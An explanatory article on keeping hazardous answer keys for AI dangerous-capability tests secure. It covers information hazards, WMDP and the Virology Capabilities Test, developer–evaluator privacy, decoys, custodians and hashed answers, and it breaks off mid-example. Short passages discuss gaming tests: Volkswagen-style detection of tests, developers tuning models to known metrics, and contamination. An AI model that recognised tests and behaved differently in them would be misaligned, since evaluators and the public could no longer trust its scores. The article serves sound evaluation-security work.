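# Handling hazardous answer keys in AI capability tests

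## Why some answer keys are dangerous to hold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. In many of the tests, the model answers a list of questions and somebody marks its answers against an answer key. Unlike most answer keys, one for questions about weapons and attacks contains the information that people hope the model will not give out, so the people who build the test have to decide who may write, store and read it.

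### What grading requires

UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a harmless example. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the correct answer, which Inspect calls the target, is "Canberra". The question and whatever it takes to grade it make up one item, and the correct answers to all the items make up the answer key. Once the model has replied, a small program called a scorer compares the reply with the target and returns a score. In this ordinary design both texts have to sit in the same computer, in readable form, at the moment of comparison. (Comparing hashes, codes computed from the two texts, is one way around that.)

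Matching text works for the Canberra question but not for another item in the tutorial, which asks what attributes a programmer should set on cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser, for strong security. The target is "secure samesite and httponly", and a model can give that advice in many different wordings. So Inspect passes the reply and the target to a language model, which checks whether they agree. Unless the user picks another grader, the model under test grades its own replies, so Inspect sends the correct answer to wherever that model runs, quite possibly its developer's servers. Inspect then writes a log, which an analyst can turn into a table that lists each item's question, target and score in one row.

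By the time a test has been graded, the person who wrote the answer knows it, and copies are in the dataset file, the grader's prompt and the log. This doesn't matter if the question asks for the capital of Australia and the answer is Canberra, but it is a risk if the answer could help someone cause serious harm.

### From exam to manual

Benchmark developers normally publish questions and correct answers together. If specialists in biological weapons wrote a benchmark on bioterrorism and published it this way, it would be what *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) calls a "compendium" on the topic, or a publicly available "FAQ". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general problem an information hazard, a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. *Hashmarks* proposes a way to test models on subjects like bioterrorism without publishing the answers.

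Broad coverage and correct answers make a test good, but they also make its key useful to an attacker. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) started from threat models, which are accounts of how an attack might proceed, and wrote questions an attacker might face along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked every WMDP question. The long-form biology questions in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and come with detailed rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a written answer. Someone searching the web for the same material would have to work out what to ask and then separate sound answers from bad ones, whereas specialists have already done both for anyone who holds the answer key.

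Li and colleagues decided against such a key, arguing that "directly building a dataset of sensitive information" would make malicious actors more capable. On this view, the file is a risk before anyone publishes it, because an outsider could steal it, an employee could copy it, or someone could send it to the wrong person by mistake.

The size of the risk is harder to judge. Bricman does not measure what an attacker would gain from a leaked key, and Li and colleagues rely on earlier literature for the point. They also warn that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of making a weapon, and the same is presumably true of a person with a stolen key. Many leaked answers would probably add little to what a determined reader can already find. But the items that would add the most are likely to be the ones that best show whether a model is dangerous,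 so an evaluator cannot simply drop them.

### The parties and the four things to protect

Experts write the items and know their answers. The evaluator, whom Bricman calls the auditor, assembles the test and is responsible for it. The developer owns the model and is often the evaluator's customer as well. The model has to read the questions to answer them, and it normally runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can see whatever the model is given. The public wants to know whether it can believe the score, but it includes the few people who should never see the answers. Bricman wants outsiders to be able to check how much they already know about the subject while learning as little more about it as possible.

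Four things pass among these parties and may need protection: the questions, the answer key, the model's outputs and the scores on single items.

Even without its answer, a question can be hazardous because it shows the reader what specialists think is worth asking. Bricman calls this an attention hazard. He cites a 2004 article in *The Atlantic* about an al-Qaeda hard drive. According to the article, the group put effort into biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly expressed concern about how easily they could be made. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accordingly advises evaluators to publish one example question and remove hazardous details such as the name of the virus.

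A model's correct output is as hazardous as the key because it contains the same information. If a model answers ninety out of a hundred items correctly, its output file contains ninety entries of the key, perhaps with more explanation than the experts gave. Good testing increases this hazard. On OpenAI's long-form biology questions, the company's released models scored about 0%, against an approximate expert baseline of 20%, because they always refused to answer, so the score doesn't show what they know. To find out, evaluators need a model that does not refuse, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls a helpful-only model. A capable model of that kind will write out the dangerous answer in full. The public release of *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, therefore contains only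 sanitised versions of responses as well as prompts, with placeholders for the restricted substances, quantities and procedures.

Scores on individual items can be hazardous because they show someone who holds only the hundred outputs which ten are wrong. Bricman points out that publishing only the total is a weaker defence than it seems if an attacker can submit answers more than once. For example, an attacker who answers three geography questions, one of them with "Canberra", and gets a total of two can change "Canberra" to "Sydney" and submit again. If the total drops to one, "Canberra" was right. Item scores can also show which dangerous tasks a particular model does well, and the Frontier Model Forum would share such specific weaknesses only with the few parties who have to act on them.

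### Preventing harm and preventing contamination

Evaluators have two reasons to keep a test secret, though people often speak of them as one. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists them separately: the items may contain sensitive information, and they may end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a contaminated model to a student who has peeked at the exam paper, and whose perfect score is therefore meaningless. Scores can rise even when items only resemble the training data, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

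Evaluators keep answer keys secret to prevent contamination and to prevent harm. To prevent contamination, they have to keep the test items out of training data only while the test is in use, and they can write new questions if the items leak. They have to keep harmful information from people who might use it even after the test is retired, because new questions don't undo the leak of a dangerous method.

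A measure can therefore serve one purpose without serving the other. The full dataset for VirBench, a test for AI agents that work with viral sequence data, is not public. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) explains that models might otherwise pick up the answers in training. Researchers can request access. Sharing on request is a sensible way to keep the answers away from programs that collect training data from the web, but if the key were dangerous, each copy sent out would be another chance of a leak.

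Li and colleagues instead removed sensitive and export-controlled material and replaced it with questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. They then published several thousand of these questions. The filtering limits the harm but does not prevent contamination, since any developer can now train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. It also makes the test less accurate, because the score is now a proxy for the hazardous knowledge.

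Restricting access to a test can keep it from the general public without ruling out contamination. *BioTIER* (2026) presents 542 prompts for checking whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. It plans to offer them to AI developers for pre-release testing, with additional vetting for one kind of access by biosecurity researchers. The developers would then hold prompts that test their own models, so preventing contamination would depend on their conduct.

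The need to keep a test uncontaminated applies to its methods as well as its items. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which put software in its cars that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and changed how the emission controls behaved. They add that an AI developer would hardly need detection software, since developers usually know when a test is taking place. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI likewise says it wants companies to be able to trust its results without seeing its full methodology.

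### The mutual privacy problem

The evaluator is not the only party with secrets. Bucknall and colleagues set the conflict out with two actors, a model owner M (the developer) and an evaluator E. Write I_M for the information that M has and I_E for the information that E has. "Information" is broad here and takes in model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is), datasets, and even assurances that something is so. Each side has a private set, P_M ⊂ I_M and P_E ⊂ I_E, which it wants to keep from the other. In symbols, M wants P_M ∩ I_E = ∅ and E wants P_E ∩ I_M = ∅. Each side also has a required set, the things it needs from the other for the evaluation to go ahead, so that R_E ⊂ I_M and R_M ⊂ I_E. Conflict can arise in two places:

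- P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅: the evaluator needs something that the developer wishes to keep private.
- P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅: the developer needs something that the evaluator wishes to keep private.

Either one alone is a privacy problem, and the two together are a mutual privacy problem. (The paper's description of the first formula in words swaps the parties; the reading above follows from the definitions of the sets.) Goodwill alone does not help, because the evaluator can get everything it needs only if the developer gives up a secret. If M hands over all of R_E, the part that also belongs to P_M enters I_E, so P_M ∩ I_E is no longer empty.

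The developer's private set includes the model's weights, architecture, training data and details of its safeguards. Evaluators would like a version without safeguards, a way to confirm that the tested version is the one on sale, and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which make results statistically steadier. Developers have good reason to be reluctant. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use those probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to get help with a cyberattack.

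The conflict in the other direction is weaker. Bucknall and colleagues concede that a developer may not need to see the questions themselves. It needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and handling the model securely. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, which exposes the questions. Much of the technical work on private testing tries to remove this conflict by giving the developer assurance without revealing the questions.

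In practice, evaluators have usually exposed their questions to the developer by sending them to the model through an interface on the developer's servers. UK AISI asks developers to guarantee that they won't log the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. They give the example of ARC-AGI, a benchmark whose creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. Evaluations are also voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. If a developer has published the weights, an evaluator can download the model and run the test in private. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is therefore too broad in its claim that one side had to take the risk in every earlier evaluation. OpenMined makes software to remove that risk.

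Bucknall and colleagues consider two arguments for less secrecy, that the public should see evaluators' work in order to judge its quality and that developers could help if they knew more. After an outside audit in 2023, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that developers can help by giving them more access to the model and more information about it. For a hazardous key, their argument seems the stronger one, because publishing the key for scrutiny would cause the harm that the test is supposed to warn of.

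A hazardous key also adds a conflict that a two-actor model leaves out. The expert, X, may have good reason to keep the answers from the evaluator too, because each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, but the evaluator needs something to grade against. In the same notation, P_X ∩ R_E ≠ ∅. Protecting the evaluator from the developer does not resolve this conflict.

### Four questions for any arrangement

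Anyone who proposes a way to run such a test should be able to answer four questions about it.

1. Who can read the answers? In an ordinary run these are the experts, the evaluator's staff, whoever operates the grading model and anyone who opens the log.

2. Who can read the questions? When the evaluator sends them through the developer's interface, the developer can.

3. Who can read the outputs? Hiding them from one party can leave them open to another. In the August 2026 trial that OpenMined describes, an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer, hid both the prompts and the responses from Google, whose model was under test. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, one of the two evaluators, decrypted and graded its own run. The prompts came from a general safety suite. With questions about weapons, AVERI's staff would have been holding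 the dangerous text.

4. Who can verify the score? With a public benchmark, anyone who can query the model can repeat the test, and each restriction on reading the items takes people off that list. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent third party and print its statement in their report. Readers then have to trust that party in place of the evidence.

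## Deciding what to withhold and who may read it

A dangerous answer is easiest to handle before anyone writes it down. Once it exists as a file, someone has to store it, restrict who can read it and eventually destroy it. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to write each proposed item at all and, if so, who may read the question and who may read the answer.

### Kinds of information hazard

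Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which true information can cause harm. He did not try to work out how common or serious the harms are, so his typology can help a reviewer notice a hazard but not measure it. Five of his classes bear on answer keys:

- A data hazard comes from spreading specific data, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from spreading a general idea, even without the details. A capable reader may be able to supply those, and sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing can be done.
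- An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a particularly potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public.
- An enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy, or a potential one, becomes stronger by obtaining information.
- A knowing-too-much hazard is the risk that people become targets because of what they know.

Suppose croissants were dangerous, and a test item asked how long a baker should chill the dough between folds to keep the butter from breaking through. The answer, thirty minutes, is a data hazard. The question is an idea hazard because it tells the reader to fold butter into dough and chill it between folds. Both facts are in plenty of cookbooks, but including them in a test of dangerous baking signals that they are important, which creates an attention hazard. The key could also reach a hostile baker, which is an enemy hazard, and the staff who keep it may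 have to worry about who knows they have it.

Bostrom explains attention hazards by noting that there are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find out which would work best. Defenders narrow that search for him when they concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities. An answer may therefore still be worth withholding even if it is already on the internet.

### Judging an item before anyone writes it

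A reviewer can first judge a proposed test item by a one-line description, such as "chilling times for folded dough", before anyone writes the item. Everyone who reviews a finished item learns what it contains, so it makes sense to reject the worst candidates at this stage.

The reviewer should ask what the answer would add to openly available material. One way to check is to give someone without specialist training a web browser and a few hours. If they find the answer and can tell it is right, the item adds little information, though it may still draw attention to the answer.

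This check conflicts with a common standard of quality. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) out of practical laboratory problems. SecureBio wanted to measure knowledge that is hard to look up, so it threw out every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The questions that remain after such a filter are those whose answers add most to what a web search would give. An evaluator that uses this filter therefore needs a separate check for hazard. SecureBio also left out a small portion of virology material that it judged too hazardous.

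Items can be more dangerous together than apart, because facts that are harmless alone can make up most of a hazardous procedure when put in the right order. Li and colleagues make a similar point about cyberweapons, which need several components, such as a payload, a trigger and a means of infection. A reviewer who looks at items one at a time will miss this, so the reviewer has to compare each new item with those already accepted and check whether it completes a sequence. If it does, the evaluator can leave out a step or give different steps to different people. SecureBio told prospective question writers in an FAQ that compartmentalising the information was at the top of its priorities, and that it was designing the evaluation to limit models' access to the full set.

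The question also needs its own review. A specialist who has not seen the answer can read the question and list everything it implies. From the croissant question, the specialist would infer that the dough needs several folds, that it must be cold, and that the process goes wrong when butter escapes. More general wording would reveal less, but several answers might then be correct, making the question harder to grade.

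A reviewer deciding whether to withhold an answer should consider who could use it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, quote virology experts who say that work on synthetic viruses requires well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. An answer that helps only people who already have such a laboratory helps few people, many of whom probably know it already. An answer that removes the last obstacle for a large number of people is much worse. The reviewer should write down what skills and equipment the imagined user has and lacks. Without that record, the reviewer may label an answer sensitive mainly because its topic sounds frightening.

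Reviewers will disagree, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining their judgements. When building WMDP, a benchmark of proxy questions, Li and colleagues immediately removed any question that a domain expert flagged based on their own view of the risk. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts judged the sensitivity of every question in those subjects.

Withholding an item whenever any reviewer flags it is cautious, but it also removes harmless items. If three reviewers judge independently and each catches 80% of the hazardous items, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of those items get past all three. But if each reviewer also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless items, the test loses 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of them. Real reviewers share training and assumptions, so they will all miss the same hazard more often than this calculation suggests.

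### Six choices

After the review, the evaluator can drop an item, replace it, or keep it as it is. If the evaluator keeps it, there are four options for who may read it, ranging from everyone to a few officials.

| Choice | Who can read the answer | Cost to validity | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | Nobody, if nobody has written it | The test no longer covers that knowledge | Outsiders may not know about the gap |
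| Replace it with a safer proxy | Anyone, if the evaluator publishes it | The score measures related knowledge | None, if the evaluator publishes it |
| Publish question and answer | Anyone | Developers can train on the item | None |
| Publish the question only | The experts, and anyone who can work it out | The answer has to suit a private method of grading | Outsiders cannot see whether the key is right |
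| Share under agreement | Each approved recipient | Small at first, but each copy may leak into training data | Outsiders need permission to check anything |
| Keep it with a government body | Authorised officials and experts | Small for the item itself, but few people can correct it | Outsiders may see only a summary |

Dropping hazardous items from a test makes a low score more reassuring than it should be, because a model that is expert in the dropped topics scores the same as one that knows nothing about them. The evaluator can correct for this by saying that the test leaves out some hazardous material, without saying which.

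A proxy keeps some of the information. Li and colleagues use three sorts: precursors, which are knowledge someone needs earlier on; neighbours, which are knowledge close to the sensitive topic; and components, which are single parts of it. If the sensitive topic were making croissants, a precursor would be how to make plain dough, a neighbour would be the method for puff pastry, and a component would be the right temperature for the butter. A low score on a proxy test is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, and Ho and Berg likewise find poor performance on such benchmarks reassuring but good performance highly ambiguous.

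A sharing agreement can be undemanding. SecureBio shares the collections of biology papers that accompany WMDP for research on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. A researcher fills in a request form with the names and institutions of all collaborators and promises not to pass the collections on. Li and colleagues gathered the papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical literature. Restricting a collection of published papers makes sense if the collection is more hazardous than its parts, though copyright could also be a reason. A promise like this discourages careless copying and gives the owner a list of people to ask after a leak, but it would hardly stop a determined thief.

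### Two decisions: WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP and VCT both avoid the most hazardous questions. WMDP's builders then published what was left, and SecureBio restricted access to it.

The first release of WMDP, in 2024, had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version that Li and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference that July has 3,668. Anyone can run it because it is included in an open collection of tests, as Inspect Evals' *WMDP* explains. Li and colleagues wanted it public because existing tests were private and covered only a few paths to an attack, which made it hard for other researchers to work on reducing the risk.

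In their announcement of the benchmark, Li and colleagues also say they held the most hazardous questions back from the public set. They used the public proxies to guide their unlearning method, and report that the models also lost the knowledge that the private questions tested. On the public biology questions, the score of one small model fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The result suggests that the proxies and the hazardous material are related. It is weaker evidence that a high score on the proxies predicts a high score on the hazardous questions, because a method that damaged a model's grasp of the whole subject would lower both. Reviewing items after writing them also has a drawback, because it left Li and colleagues with a dataset of sensitive information, which they had argued against building.

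By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP largely saturated, meaning that the strongest models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. They also thought that many of its questions resembled a science quiz more than real laboratory work, perhaps because Li and colleagues designed it partly for unlearning. Publication may have raised scores by letting the questions into training data. But models improved quickly on most public biology benchmarks in those years, so the scores alone don't show how much publication contributed.

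VCT has 322 questions, a figure that AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* also gives. An image accompanies 221 of them, and the other 101 are text only. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* names the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC as SecureBio's partners in the study. According to SecureBio, 68 experts with an average of almost six years' research experience contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither writers nor reviewers knew who the others were. That review and the web-search trial removed over a third of the questions.

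SecureBio's FAQ sets out the terms of access. It does not name VCT, but it lists the same minimum of one year's graduate-level laboratory research and describes the same kind of practical, partly visual questions. The test would not be open access, and SecureBio reserved the right to publish nothing, publish part of it or grant access case by case. SecureBio said it would keep the underlying data separate from AI developers and make the results available to organisations with a record of handling such datasets responsibly. It barred question writers from drafting with language models, which would have sent the questions to a developer before the test existed. The FAQ dates from before the release, so the final terms may differ.

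The separation from developers can't have been complete. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that all the leading AI companies have cited SecureBio's tests in the documents accompanying their models. An ordinary run on a proprietary model would have exposed the questions to the model's developer.

Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative than WMDP because it tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratories rarely write down. Of the three most widely used biology benchmarks, it was also the only one they did not regard as saturated. When SecureBio published its results in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Newer models have probably scored higher. SecureBio stresses that VCT does not measure hazard as such, since it covers standard methods that researchers use daily for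 beneficial work, so it too is a proxy. SecureBio calls how scores on such benchmarks translate into real-world risk "an open question".

VCT has therefore kept more of its value, though secrecy is probably only part of the reason. Its questions were also harder and closer to laboratory practice from the start. Ho and Berg could criticise WMDP's individual questions because those were public, whereas outsiders judging VCT must rely mostly on SecureBio's description and a few examples.

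### When the question gives too much away

A hashmark is a test that withholds only the answers, publishing them as hashes alongside readable questions. When it was proposed, someone who was writing sensitive tests replied that the questions were the bigger problem, because they necessarily contain too much dangerous information even without the answers. In the croissant question, for example, the answer, "thirty minutes", is the least useful part, and the question contains the rest of the method. The more carefully an expert words a question so that it has only one correct answer, the more of the method it is likely to contain.

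Openly keeping something secret can also make people look for it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bricman accepts that hashed answers could have this effect, and expects them to attract both people who want the answers and people who merely want to show that they can break the protection.

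As a remedy, Bricman suggests that a test could mix a few hazardous questions into a large number of harmless ones, which would serve as decoys. He draws the idea from leaks of hashed passwords. These often leak by the million, but attackers have limited time, most of the accounts are unimportant, and the important ones are hard to pick out.

### What decoys do to a score

In Bricman's example, 10% of the items are high-stakes, so a 100-item test would have 10 high-stakes items and 90 decoys. A model that answers every decoy correctly but fails every high-stakes item would score 90%, while one that answers only the high-stakes items correctly would score 10%. The published total would make the first model look far more dangerous, even though the second is the harmful one.

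The same problem affects most other scores. Let S be the number of correct answers and h the number of high-stakes items among them. The model can't have got more than 90 decoys right, so h is at least S − 90, and it can't be negative. It is also at most 10 and at most S. For any total from 10 to 90, h can therefore be anything from 0 to 10. Only a total above 90 guarantees that the model got any high-stakes items right. A score of 95, for example, means it got at least five of the ten right.

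A model could quite plausibly score 90% and still miss every high-stakes item. Bricman calls this case and its opposite extremely unlikely. If a model's ten mistakes fell at random, the chance that they would hit exactly the ten high-stakes items would be about 1 in 17 trillion. But mistakes don't fall at random, because high-stakes questions are likely to be harder than decoys, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may answer every decoy and refuse the rest. The opposite case, getting only the high-stakes items right, would take a model with very narrow expertise.

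An evaluator that knows which items are decoys can avoid the problem by scoring the other ten separately. The decoys then still hide the important questions from readers but no longer affect the result. However, a score based on ten items is imprecise. If a model has an even chance of getting each item right, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for a hundred items of the same kind. Outsiders can also no longer grade a model on the high-stakes part, because they don't know which items to count.

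The decoys also may not protect much. With 10 real items in 100, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to investigate ten leads for each useful one, and someone planning an attack might accept that extra work. Raising the figure to a thousand leads would take 9,990 decoys, which would cost about half a million dollars at WMDP's rate of roughly $50 a question. An attacker with some training or a good language model may also be able to pick out the decoys. A decoy that could fool an expert would have to look important, and a question like that may well be hazardous itself. The critic of the hashmark proposal thought that decoys would be necessary but that many questions would remain unsafe to ask among any plausible number of them. That seems right for the worst items, since adding decoys doesn't remove the hazardous information from the real question.

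Bricman also considers hiding the questions themselves, perhaps by converting them into text that only a model can follow, though another model might translate them back. A test could also come in stages, where correct answers to one batch unlock the next, so that only readers who already know the first batch would see the second. But this would concentrate attention on the first batch, which everybody can read, and a model that failed it would never face the later questions.

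### Giving both secrets to a third party

The critic preferred a custodian that works like an escrow company, which holds property for two parties who do not trust each other. The evaluator sends the custodian its questions and key, and the developer sends a copy of its model. The custodian runs the test on a secure group of computers, reports the score, deletes everything and proves to both sides that it has done so. Competitors on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, already submit models and get back scores on a private test in a similar way, but without the security.

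Custody is better than decoys for very hazardous items because the evaluator can ask exactly what it wants to know without publishing even the questions. But it concentrates the danger in one place. The custodian has the key, the questions, the model's weights and, by the end of the run, the model's dangerous outputs, so it is an obvious target for spies.

Deletion is hard to prove, because deleting data from one disk doesn't rule out a copy on another. Another participant in the discussion suggested that strict confidentiality agreements could substitute for proof. An agreement deters leaks somewhat, because the injured party can sue, but it can't make anyone forget a method. The same participant pointed out that a large model is difficult to move out of the developer's specialised systems. The critic had also imagined an inspector going to the developer's data centre and taking responsibility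 for deleting the questions and logs there.

According to Google DeepMind (2026), the enclave in the August 2026 trial let both sides keep their secrets instead of handing them over to a custodian.

### When the law decides

Sometimes the evaluator has no choice about who may hold a key. Under classification law, a government can restrict information whose spread would damage national security. In general, only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may then read it, and only on government-approved computers. An answer that an expert writes from classified knowledge is also classified, so a private evaluator without cleared staff cannot hold it. Even marking a model's answer correct can disclose a secret by confirming what a reader could otherwise only suspect. To avoid these problems, officials can keep the sensitive knowledge and give the developer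 something less sensitive to work with, as the US nuclear agency did with Anthropic.

US officials may also classify a set of individually unclassified facts if the set reveals something that the separate facts do not. Even an answer key compiled entirely from open sources could therefore raise a classification question.

Export-control law covers technical information as well as goods. It can require a licence before anyone sends such information abroad, and under US rules, showing it to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. So an evaluator with international staff might need permission to show them the key. The rules are generally more lenient about information that is already public. Before they published WMDP, Li and colleagues had outside lawyers assess it under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations and Export Administration Regulations.

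These laws set a minimum. Officials wrote them with weapons, secrets and trade in mind, and publishing an item can be legal but still unwise. The laws also differ between countries, so an evaluator that shares a key across a border has to follow both countries' rules.

### The case against secrecy

Few people can check a private test. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *P4Bench*, a proposal for verifiable mathematics tests, point out that the community has to trust the organiser of a private benchmark to validate the problems, run the test, verify the answers and report the scores. Experts make mistakes, and SecureBio itself noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. Anyone can look into such a case if the test is public.

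Developers that keep test items secret also tend to withhold other details of the test. Ho and Berg give an example from the document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic ran a trial to see whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and defined the dangerous level of help as a multiple of the score that people reached with the internet alone, which was 25%. The document did not give the range of the scale, so Ho and Berg ask whether a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, which is possible only if the scale goes beyond 100%. Publishing the range would not have helped an attacker. Ho and Berg conclude that worry about information hazards is unlikely to fully explain such gaps, and note that companies have an incentive to test or report too little. Secrecy also makes models harder to compare, since outsiders rarely learn how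 one company's model performs on another company's private test.

The hazard may also be smaller than the secrecy implies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) asks for more precise accounts of how AI would raise the risk of physical harm, and for experiments with proper controls and realistic conditions, in place of assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour. Sceptics whom Ho and Berg discuss argue that making a biological weapon depends on physical skill and access to laboratories. This argument applies to stolen answer keys as much as to AI models, since a list of answers can supply neither. Ho and Berg think that it may overstate the importance of physical skill, and they still find the risk hard to rule out. Outsiders who cannot see the items cannot tell whether an evaluator has found something terrible or has been too cautious, and they may conclude from the secrecy itself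 that the danger is great.

These are good arguments for publishing more about a test, but weaker ones for publishing the hazardous answers. An evaluator can usually disclose the number of items, the range of the scale, the qualifications of the reviewers and the rule for excluding questions without helping an attacker. Even this carries some risk. Bucknall and colleagues cite the concern that developers will build their models to satisfy any metric they know about. An evaluator can publish a withheld item later but cannot take back a published one. That justifies withholding an item when in doubt, as long as someone records the reason and sets a date to reconsider it.

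## Publishing questions with hashed answers

If an evaluator decides that its questions are safe to publish but its answers are not, other people need a way to grade a model without reading the key. In December 2023 Paul Bricman of Straumli AI proposed the hashmark, which adapts the method that websites use to check passwords. Its main attraction is that even the evaluator doesn't need to see the answers.

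### How a website checks a password

A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a fixed-length code that is easy to compute from the text but infeasible to reverse. If the site kept a readable list of passwords, anyone who broke into its server would have them all. Encrypting the list would help only partly, because the server needs a key to decrypt it and a thief may find the key there too. When someone registers, the site hashes the password, stores the hash and discards the password. When they log in, the site hashes what they type and compares the two hashes. If the hashes match, the passwords almost certainly match too, because two different texts hardly ever produce the same hash.

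Changing a single character changes the whole code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. So a thief who hashes a guess and gets the wrong code can't tell whether the guess was close.

The thief can still keep guessing. In a brute-force attack, the thief hashes every possible sequence of characters until one matches. A dictionary attack is quicker because it uses a list of likely candidates, such as common passwords. The thief can even hash that list once, save the results in a table and look up stolen codes from many websites in it. Websites have two defences that matter for hashmarks:

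- A salt is a piece of text that the site adds to a password before hashing it. It isn't secret, and the site stores it next to the code. If each user has a different salt, the same password produces a different code for each of them, so the thief can't prepare one table for everybody.
- Slow hashing means choosing a hash function that deliberately takes a lot of time or memory to compute. Somebody who logs in once a day will hardly notice a delay of half a second, but it is a serious obstacle to a thief with a million guesses to try.

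### The hashmark protocol

In a hashmark, the expert who writes an answer is like the user who registers a password, and the developer who tests a model is like the user who logs in. Bricman's protocol has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, then hashes every answer with a slow hash function, using the question as the salt. The expert sends the evaluator the questions and the codes but keeps the answers.
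2. The evaluator sends each expert the questions that the other experts wrote, without the codes. The experts answer the questions they are confident about, leave the others blank, hash their answers in the same way and send back the codes.
3. The evaluator discards any item that too few experts answered, and any item for which their codes disagree.
4. The evaluator publishes the remaining questions and codes. Anyone can now put the questions to a model, hash its answers exactly as the experts did and see which codes match.

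The evaluator withholds the codes in the second step because an expert who had the code could try answers until one matched. The experts' agreement would then be much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

The grading rule can be written as a formula. Let qᵢ be the text of question i, hᵢ the published code and aᵢ the model's answer. Let N be a normalisation rule, which puts an answer into a standard form, and let H(text, salt) be the slow hash function. The score on the item is

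sᵢ = 1 if H(N(aᵢ), qᵢ) = hᵢ, and sᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The score on a test of n items is the average, S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

If no one can recover the answers from the hashes, this arrangement resolves the conflict between the expert and the evaluator, because the evaluator no longer needs the answers to build the test. The experts see one another's questions but not one another's answers. The developer runs the test on its own computers, so its model's weights and outputs stay there. But the developer can see which of the model's answers are correct, so by the end it has a verified answer to every question the model got right.

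Outsiders have to trust the developer's report of the score. Bricman says a hashmark is useful only to people who really want to know what their own model can do. He hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that somebody did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, would one day let developers prove their scores. Zhao and colleagues have since proposed using such proofs for private tests of mathematics.

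### One item from start to finish

Suppose the melting points of metals were dangerous information, and an expert, Anna, wrote this question: "Most drink cans are made mainly of one metal. Name it, and give the melting point of the pure metal." The answer is aluminium, which melts at about 660.3 °C.

People could write that answer in dozens of ways, so the evaluator first has to set a normalisation rule. Bricman requires everyone to hash answers in exactly the same way but doesn't spell out such a rule. A suitable rule here would be to write the British name of the metal in lower case, then one space, then the temperature in degrees Celsius, rounded to the nearest whole number, without the unit. The answer then becomes "aluminium 660".

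Anna hashes "aluminium 660" with the question as the salt and gets the code 7c1e (a real one would be much longer). She sends the question and the code to the evaluator, who forwards the question and the normalisation rule to two other experts, Ben and Carla.

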